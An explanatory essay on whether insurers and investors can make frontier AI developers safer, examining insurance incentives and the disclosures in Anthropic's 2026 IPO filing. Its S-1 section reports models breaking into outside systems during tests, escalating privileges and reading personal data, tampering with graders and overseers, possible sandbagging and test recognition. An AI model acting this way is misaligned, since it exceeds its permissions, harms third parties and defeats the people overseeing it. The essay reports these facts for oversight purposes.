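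NEIL, the nuclear operators' mutual insurer, covers its members for damage to their own plants and the cost of outages. A meltdown destroys the operator's plant and threatens its neighbours, so precautions that protect NEIL's money also protect the public. But an AI agent can do great damage to outsiders without harming the developer's own computers. A mutual for AI would therefore need to cover outsiders' claims to have the same reason to prevent that damage.

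The nuclear record weakens one common objection to AI insurance, that nobody can price a risk without years of losses. Trout reports that by the 1970s nuclear insurers expected about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, while the latest government report at the time estimated one per 20,000. For a fleet of 70 reactors, the insurers' estimate means one incident about every six years, and the government's means one about every 286 years. The insurers' estimate turned out to be the right order of magnitude.

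Among types of insurance, cyber is the most similar to AI in how quickly the risk changes. Insurers once relied on yearly questionnaires, but many now scan customers' systems continuously and require controls such as a second login step. The best quarter of American cyber insurers have had much lower loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) than the rest. They may have made their customers safer, or they may have chosen safer customers or charged more. An insurer that collects $10 million in premiums and pays $4 million in claims has a loss ratio of 40%. If it raised its prices by half and kept the same customers and claims, its loss ratio would fall to 27%, but its customers would be no safer.

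A German survey found that insured cyber losses rose by about 70% while losses across the economy rose by about 250%, so insured losses roughly halved relative to all losses. Better security may explain some of the gap. But insurers reject the weakest applicants, and companies that buy cover may already take security more seriously. Lower limits and new exclusions would also hold down insured losses, even if attackers did just as much damage. A better test would follow similar companies before and after some of them bought cover.

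Trout cites a study of American car insurance by Jin and Vasserman that separates selection from cause. It examined drivers who let their insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to volunteer, but the volunteers also became 30% safer after they joined. Trout also cites a study by Cohen and Dehejia that found strong evidence that car insurance made drivers less careful. The two results are compatible if being insured makes people less careful and being monitored reverses that effect. An insurer that covers a developer without monitoring it may therefore do more harm than good.

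Compulsory insurance reduces the selection problem, since careless companies have to buy it too. Probe International's *Private insurance reduces environmental accidents* describes research finding that leaks from underground fuel tanks declined when petrol stations had to carry private insurance. Owners could lower their premiums by buying equipment that made leaks less likely.

### How insurance can increase harm

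Competition between insurers can worsen moral hazard, the best-known danger. In the earlier example, suppose a strict insurer requires the better containment system and charges $3 million, so the developer spends $4.5 million in all. A rival also charges $3 million but doesn't require the system, because it wrongly believes the risk is just as low without it. The developer saves $1.5 million by choosing the rival, which then faces expected claims of $4 million a year. Yet the rival has about a 66% chance of going ten years without a claim, and may look like the better-run insurer during that time. An underwriter who earns a bonus for selling policies may also leave long before the loss occurs.

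An assessor can compare the terms that different insurers offered the same developer. If the winning insurer dropped a test or an inspection that others required, its willingness to insure the developer is poor evidence of safety.

Insurers may also find lawyers a better investment than engineers, because they pay for successful claims and have no direct stake in harm that never leads to one. After some cyberattacks, Trout writes, insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Withholding the findings makes a lawsuit against the policyholder harder to win but leaves the policyholder less able to prevent the next attack. Insurers can also be sued over their safety advice, which gives them another reason to offer less of it. An assessor should ask what an insurer's "risk management services"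 consist of, and whether any engineer has tested the developer's systems.

Insurance can also change the behaviour of outsiders, a problem called third-party moral hazard (*Third Party Moral Hazard*, 2019). A ransomware gang that finds an insurance policy on a victim's network knows how much the victim can afford to pay. If a company would pay at most $1 million of its own money but has $5 million of ransom cover, the gang can demand $4 million, and the higher reward makes more attacks worthwhile. An attacker could trick an AI agent with access to company files into revealing the policy, so the agent should not be able to read it. Ben-Shahar and Logue note that policy limits also tend to determine the size of legal settlements, so a large limit may attract larger claims.

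Avraham and Porat argue more broadly in *The Dark Side of Insurance* that insurers as a group have a long-term interest in keeping risk high, because without risk they would have nothing to sell, even though each insurer gains in the short term when its own customers become safer. Other scholars dispute this, and the argument is weaker for a mutual insurer, because its policyholders own it.

### Trout's conditions, applied to frontier developers

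Trout first asks what already makes a company too careless, then whether insurers would put in the effort to correct it. He doesn't estimate how large any of the effects are.

He expects insurers to add little where customers already punish bad products. A developer already has a reason to fix its chatbot's false answers, because doing so wins business. But preventing a rare catastrophe that would mostly hurt outsiders brings in few customers. Developers may also think they are more likely to fail by falling behind a competitor than because of a huge lawsuit. An insurer that covers several developers doesn't care which of them gets ahead.

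Such an insurer could also fund the safety research that no developer wants to pay for alone. In an invented example, a $6 million project would reduce expected losses by $2 million at each of five developers. An insurer that covered only one of them would lose money on the project, but one that covered all five would save $10 million. This is one reason Trout prefers a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual, to a competitive market.

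He also expects insurers to be less overconfident than young companies run by optimistic founders. European insurers, for example, must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, so they have to think about rare disasters, though this helps only if someone has told them which disasters to consider.

Trout had previously treated AI developers' inability to pay for a catastrophe as the main reason to insure them, but he found that it mattered less than he had expected. Using figures from mid-2025, he judged that a $20 billion liability, about the most that commercial insurers could cover, was very unlikely to bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon but could plausibly bankrupt many start-ups. He was uncertain about Anthropic, which now has several times that sum in liquid funds. A $20 billion policy would therefore do little to change what Anthropic stands to lose in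 a disaster of that size. The case for insuring such a company depends more on what an insurer would inspect, require and research.

Whether insurers would do that work depends partly on how many customers they have. Inspecting a handful of large developers is practical, but inspecting thousands of small businesses costs too much per policy. Ben-Shahar and Logue note that health insurers rarely know which dangerous products their customers use, whereas a manufacturer's liability insurer can examine the product's design. Similarly, an insurer that covers deployers can influence how they set up their agents but has little power over the model.

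Self-insurance removes the outside check, because an insurer owned by the company it covers can't easily refuse that company, even if it employs good engineers. Google and Microsoft already use such insurers, the captives discussed earlier, and Trout expects large AI companies to do the same for catastrophic risks if ordinary insurers exclude them.

An insurer has no financial reason to prevent harm that the developer would never have to pay for, whether because victims can't prove negligence or because the law gives them no claim. Strict liability would make developers pay for more of this harm, but only up to the developer's assets and the policy's limit.

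Rapid change makes it hard for insurers to price precautions. Trout replies that even crude premiums, based on a company's size and how widely customers use its systems, would discourage excessive activity. This is true of public products, but a premium based on customer use would not have reflected the risk from internal evaluations, such as the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It would also charge careful and careless developers the same amount for the same level of use.

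Trout concludes that insurance could make developers safer against catastrophes but probably won't without government intervention. His main proposal is the narrow insurance mandate described earlier. He also wants disclosure rules, clearer liability and exercises in which insurers work through possible disasters. The government could encourage developers to form a mutual insurer by promising not to take action against it under competition law, though the mutual wouldn't be allowed to exclude a developer arbitrarily. If developers still refused to form one, the government could push insurers into a joint company that had to offer the cover.

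Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more pessimistic. They doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in ways that encourage companies to reduce risk. For developers, the present market supports their view. Two of Trout's conditions hold, since there are few developers to inspect and they have strong reasons to neglect rare disasters. But insurers don't have enough money at stake. A stand-alone AI policy usually covers at most $50 million, which was about ten hours of Anthropic's revenue, on average, in the first nine months of 2026. A 15% discount on a hypothetical $2 million premium would be worth less than four minutes of that revenue, too little to influence a decision about a training run.

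Refusing to insure a developer might have more effect than offering a discount, because business customers usually expect a developer to carry general liability and cyber cover. But those policies mostly cover ordinary losses, and a rich developer can promise to pay customers itself. An insurer could influence how a developer contains its research models only if it bore a large share of any catastrophic loss, had access to the developer's internal systems, and could withhold cover that the developer can't do without. No insurer of a frontier developer is known to meet all three conditions.

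## How investors can weigh safety in their decisions

Investors have far more money than insurers with which to influence a developer. A stand-alone AI policy usually pays at most $50 million. In November 2026 investors put $107.3 billion into Anthropic, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Investors' influence depends on what kind of investor they are, and most lose some of it once they have invested.

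| Investor | What it can learn | What it can do | How it can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture investor | Private documents, if its contract says so | Negotiate a board seat, incident reports or payment in stages before it invests | Sell to a later investor or after a listing |
| Lender | Private reports, if its contract says so | Set conditions, and demand early repayment if the developer breaks them | Wait for repayment or sell the debt |
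| Public shareholder | Public filings and results | Vote, propose resolutions, and sue over misleading statements | Sell on any trading day |
| Index fund | The same, plus private meetings if it is large | Vote a large block of shares | Only when the company leaves the index |

An index fund buys every company on a published list. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic could become eligible for one such list, the Nasdaq-100, after 15 trading days. If it were added, funds that track the index would have to buy its shares regardless of any concerns about its safety.

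An investor can work through the decision in order: read the disclosures, question the managers, value the risk, seek terms, then vote or sell.

### Disclosures and disclaimers

Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October 2026, and anyone can read it on EDGAR, the SEC's free database of company filings. Risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, Boston 25 News reports. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risk factors when it listed in June.

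The length of a company's list of risks is weak evidence of candour, because the company lists risks partly to protect itself. Shareholders will struggle to claim that it misled them about a danger it described. But injured outsiders can also use a warning against the company, as they can its test results. Moran reports that advocacy groups are already suing Anthropic and other developers for allegedly building models they knew could cause catastrophic harm.

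An investor can recognise boilerplate by asking whether an outsider could have written the sentence. In September, for example, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) tried drafting an extinction warning for the AI companies' offering documents, more than six weeks before Anthropic filed. Anthropic's own warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is extraordinary in a prospectus but, unlike other passages, contains nothing that an investor could check.

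| Statement in the S-1 | Checkable? | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|
| Four models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests | Yes, because Anthropic notified the affected parties | Who noticed first, and when? |
| Those sessions lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work | Yes, from the logs | Why did nobody stop them sooner? |
| Monitoring doesn't cover every internal and external deployment | Yes, if Anthropic counts the gaps | What share of agent runs has no monitor? |
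| Anthropic suspended some evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Yes, from dated decisions | What had to change before they restarted? |
| It delayed training a powerful model over security concerns | Yes, from dated decisions | Which model, for how long, and who decided? |
| Its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline" | Not yet | What result would show a decline? |

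The first four rows come from IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, the fifth from The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, and the last from Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

A misaligned model behaves in ways its developer didn't intend, such as hiding information from the developer's staff. Anthropic told investors that its models write a growing share of its code and do more of its research, including safety research. Misaligned models could therefore damage the work meant to make later models safe. Anthropic also disclosed that models, including its own, had tried to interfere with the systems that grade or oversee them. Models used as graders had misbehaved too, so an investor who sees a good safety score should ask what graded it.

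Anthropic attributed the unauthorised access to an outside evaluation partner, whose configuration error left the models connected to the internet. One model found a password, made itself an administrator, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their tasks. In July it had reported breaches of three organisations, but the S-1 counts models instead, giving four, so an investor can't tell from these figures whether it found more breaches in between.

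Investors should read the relevant passage in Anthropic's IPO filing rather than rely on press summaries, which contradict each other. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic's own models have shown behaviour resembling blackmail. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that the filing's warning about blackmail concerns future systems and that Anthropic doesn't allege Claude behaves this way now.

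Investors can also compare the S-1 with Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which gives rough likelihoods. Anthropic argues that severe, undetected misalignment across a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", but that its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. It also concedes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports a further warning that models could "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, so a low score on a dangerous skill may not be reassuring either.

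Mills calls Anthropic's S-1 unusually candid, while Zvi thinks the company downplays both the danger and its willingness to accept real costs for safety. The filing contains many warnings but few measurements, so it supports both views.

Investors can't yet make the same comparison for OpenAI. It filed confidentially in June, but Altman later signalled that it wouldn't go ahead while safety risks were mounting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026) reports that observers expect OpenAI to list next year. When the filing becomes public, investors can check whether it discloses dates, durations and monitoring gaps for the July breach.

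### The missing figure for safety spending

*Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that a September draft of Anthropic's IPO prospectus called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear, but the draft didn't disclose what the company spends on it. The filed version doesn't explain how the company divides its computing between training, research and customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

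Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If that week was typical and the 6% applied to all of that spending, safety research used about $360 million of computing in six months, or roughly 2% of revenue. Both assumptions could be wrong, and the $360 million excludes salaries.

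The figure matters because safety research competes with paying customers for computing. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in those six months and earned $16.3 billion from them, and customers wanted more computing than the company could supply. Moving computing from safety research to customers could therefore bring in several times what it cost. An investor could ask for the safety figure every quarter under a fixed definition. A fall from 6% to 3% would be a warning, though a rise wouldn't prove that the models had become easier to control, since the company might have spent the money badly or relabelled other work.

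### Questions for management

Large investors can ask such questions in person. Before Anthropic's S-1 was public, its finance chief, Krishna Rao, took questions from would-be investors in San Francisco, according to Gizmodo, which cites CNBC. Small investors usually have to rely on filings and public calls.

Questions about past decisions are harder to evade than questions about values. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. An investor could ask when the committee learned that models had entered outsiders' systems, what it changed in response, and whether it can question engineers without their managers present.

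Investors can also draw questions from staff warnings. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, backed him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, though he considers the risk from current models low (City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). Anthropic responded by citing its testing and scaling policy. Investors could follow up by asking which test result would make the company stop training.

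Investors can partly check a developer's answers against other companies' filings. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, capefearadvisors counted 999 filings on EDGAR that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026. A cloud provider's filing may describe a contract's minimum payment more clearly than Anthropic does. Such filings are more useful for checking finances than for checking how well Anthropic controls its AI agents, because a supplier has little reason to mention an agent escaping from Anthropic's test environment.

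Investors also benefit from deciding in advance how much each answer should matter. In June, PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic 8.0 for governance and said the score could move to anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5 once the S-1 showed who controlled the company. An investor who writes down such a range is less likely to excuse bad news later.

### Putting a price on an incident

In a hypothetical example, a developer is worth $1 trillion and has a 5% chance each year of an incident that removes 40% of its value. The incident would cost shareholders $400 billion, so their expected loss is $20 billion a year. Cutting the chance to 3% reduces the expected loss to $12 billion. Shareholders should support this improvement if it costs less than the $8 billion a year it saves them, including any sales lost to delay.

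A lasting safety improvement is worth much more than a temporary one. A simple formula values a company as next year's cash for shareholders divided by (required return − growth + expected yearly loss from incidents). With cash of $70 billion, a required return of 10%, growth of 5% and an expected loss of 2%, the value is $70 billion ÷ 0.07, or $1 trillion. If the expected loss falls to 1.2%, the value rises to $70 billion ÷ 0.062, or about $1.13 trillion. Shareholders gain roughly $130 billion at once, but only if they believe the lower risk will last, so a safety policy that the next chief executive can drop is worth much less.

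The probabilities are the least reliable input, because even ten years without an incident would be only weak evidence that a company's yearly risk is 3% rather than 5%.

The calculation also leaves out extinction. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%, but an investor can't profit from that belief by choosing one asset over another because, as Zvi points out, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if everyone died. Share prices therefore reflect, at best, only the incidents that investors expect to survive.

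The $8 billion also omits most harm to other people. If an agent disables a hospital network, the developer's shareholders lose only the damages the hospitals recover in court and whatever the company loses in customers and reputation. Suppose the incident also reduces the value of other listed companies by $400 billion and costs households and governments $200 billion. The table shows what the same two-point cut is worth to different decision-makers.

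| Who decides | Loss counted | Value of the cut per year | Approves at a cost of $12 billion? | At $18 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's shareholders | $400 billion | $8 billion | No | No |
| Owners of the whole stock market | $800 billion | $16 billion | Yes | No |
| A government counting everyone | $1 trillion | $20 billion | Yes | Yes |

Large pension funds and index funds roughly fit the second row, because they own shares in nearly every listed company. They also can't avoid the risk by switching from one developer to another. In the passages quoted by Boston 25 News, Anthropic warns that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring public backlash and regulation that hurt its business.

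But owners of the whole market also bear more of the cost of caution, because they own the chipmakers and cloud companies that sell to AI developers. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. If the precaution cost the developer $12 billion a year and its suppliers another $5 billion, owners of the whole market would reject it too. Index funds also compete on low fees, so they have little reason to pay experts to study containment when rival funds' customers would share the benefit without sharing the expense.

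### Terms for new money

Investors can bargain most effectively before they pay. A venture investor could require the developer to report every escape from a test environment within 72 hours, or hold back half the money until an outsider has watched a successful emergency shutdown. These terms work best when they depend on events that the developer can't redefine later.

No safety condition of this kind is publicly known to have been part of Anthropic's 2026 financing. The buyers in its $26 billion private placement were AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which all make chips or sell computing power. They would lose sales if Anthropic slowed down, so they had little reason to ask for conditions that might slow it.

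Lenders may be unable to offer a large enough interest rate discount to influence a developer's safety decisions. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and its junior debt yields around 8.5%, according to Zvi. In a hypothetical example, a developer has a 5% yearly chance of a serious incident, one incident in five leads to default, and lenders then lose 60% of their money. The expected loss is 0.6% a year. Cutting the chance of an incident to 3% would lower the expected loss to 0.36%, so lenders could afford to cut the interest rate by at most 0.24 percentage points. On a $10 billion loan, that would save the developer $24 million a year, a tiny amount compared with the cost of delaying a major model.

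Default clauses in loan agreements could matter more for safety than interest rates. Mills reports a warning in the S-1 that failing to meet some obligations could trigger defaults under other agreements, speed up debt repayments and threaten access to computing. A safety pause that cut revenue could cause the company to miss those obligations, which gives managers a reason not to pause. Lenders could agree that a safety pause of up to 90 days doesn't count as a default. They would need an outside body to confirm the reason for the pause, because a company short of cash could otherwise call any shutdown a safety pause.

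### What a shareholder's vote can do

Anthropic's public shareholders can't force a safety measure on its founders. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the Class A shares, the kind sold to the public, together carry 49.9% of the votes on general matters. One special share carries the other 50.1%. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds that share, and they decide by majority how to vote it, so four of them can settle most questions. At the offering price, the 980 million shares on sale were about 7% of those outstanding and gave their buyers about 4% of the vote, or slightly more if non-voting shares are excluded.

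Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, the trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself, but it can replace the directors who could. Zvi doubts it is much of a safeguard, because the founders and employees together can overrule it and its members seem better suited to corporate governance than to AI safety. KSL reports that the trust's power exempts Anthropic from Nasdaq's rule requiring an independent nominating committee, and that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the nominating committee.

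The same structure protects the founders from investors who want less caution. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' interests against its stated mission and the people its conduct affects. They can use that duty to defend a costly pause. Whether this makes Anthropic safer depends on the founders' judgement, so anyone who buys shares is relying on that judgement.

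When founders hold a special share, the announced vote total can understate support among other shareholders. If 80% of Class A votes supported a proposal to publish yearly incident figures and the founders' special share opposed it, the announced support would be 39.9%. An investor should ask for the result without the special share. Anthropic listed only in November, so its public shareholders haven't yet had an annual meeting where they could vote on such a proposal.

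A shareholder proposal can be informative even if it is defeated. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the subject at its annual meetings (The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*). Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, so those proposals could fail even when many other shareholders agreed with them. This is only one case, though, and many shareholder proposals are about losses that never happen.

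### What selling achieves

Selling shares protects the investor but takes no money from the company, because another investor buys them. Anthropic had liquid funds of about $132 billion and expected about $79.4 billion more from the public offering and $26 billion from the private placement, so it could probably ignore unhappy sellers for some time. A low share price would hurt it more when it next needed to raise money, or if staff whose pay included shares began to leave.

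Insiders' sales are also hard to interpret. Most existing holders can't sell for up to 180 days, and the co-founders can't for up to 365, but other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. An engineer who sells might be worried about something she saw in the logs or might need the money to buy a house.

### Whether safety news moved the price

Demand for the shares was strong despite the warnings. On 10 November Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78, then sold the shares at $83 and raised the number on offer from 825 million to 980 million. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November, 34% above the offering price. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* reports that the gain later shrank to about 18%. SpaceX had opened 11% above its offering price after publishing far fewer pages of risks.

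Investors did not necessarily ignore safety. Anthropic had warned about AI for years, and the summer's breaches were public, so investors may have already priced in most of what the S-1 disclosed. At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting all potential shares, compared with the $2 trillion discussed in early October. Safety fears might explain part of that difference, but so might slower growth in the third quarter and falling prices for other AI shares. The National reports that Morningstar's analyst, Malik Ahmed Khan, valued the shares at $92 and named growth, computing costs and competition as the main uncertainties.

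Even a real safety improvement would be hard to detect in the share price. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, the two-point cut in the example is worth $12 billion a year, or about 66 cents a share. Analysts' valuations differed by far more, from Morningstar's $92 to Melius Research's two-year target of $155, mostly because the analysts disagreed about growth.

Researchers usually measure the effect of news by comparing a share's move that day with the move they would expect from the wider market. Suppose an AI developer's shares typically move 4% a day for unrelated reasons, and a safety incident lowers them by 3% on average. Researchers would need about eight incidents for the average fall to be twice its standard error. This method is hard to apply to Anthropic, which hasn't traded for long enough, to OpenAI, which has no public shares, and to Google DeepMind, which is a small part of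 Alphabet.

Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day in February 2023, after an advertisement showed its Bard chatbot giving a wrong answer. But Microsoft had announced an AI search engine the day before, so investors may have been more worried that Google was falling behind than that its chatbot was unsafe.

A later slump in Anthropic's shares wouldn't settle the matter either. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) cites a study by the financial firm Truist of 32 of the biggest offerings ever, which found that more than half of the stocks fell by at least 50% at some point in their first year.

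### Do markets reward caution or speed?

Anthropic told investors that it believes the market will reward safe and reliable AI. Some events support this. In April it withheld its Claude Mythos model as too dangerous for public release, a decision that could benefit the company in the long run, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's estimated value rose from about $380 billion at that time to $965 billion in May. OpenAI's safety failures, by contrast, held back a new model and contributed to the delay in the company's listing. Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road told the Los Angeles Times that model misbehaviour bears directly on whether AI companies "can scale".

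However, Anthropic's revenue also grew sharply over those months, which could explain the higher valuation even if investors weren't rewarding caution. Anthropic also lost business by refusing to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the Department of War had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other companies' models.

Stronger evidence suggests that commercial pressure favours speed. Anthropic acknowledged in the draft prospectus that new models drive its revenue and that staying at the frontier requires a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. It released a new version of Opus ten days after Amodei's essay on pacing. It also has $69.8 billion of commitments due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter pace. Zvi attributes the slower growth in that quarter partly to models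 that customers liked less than OpenAI's. Customers can notice a weaker model within days but may never learn that a developer prevented a model from escaping.

Anthropic's decision in late November to delay training its next model is a more direct test. Investors can watch whether large customers cut their spending during the delay and whether Anthropic's shares fall further than those of other AI companies. They should also check when training restarts and whether Anthropic met a condition it had set beforehand, because a delay that ends as soon as a competitor releases a better model would be weak evidence of caution.
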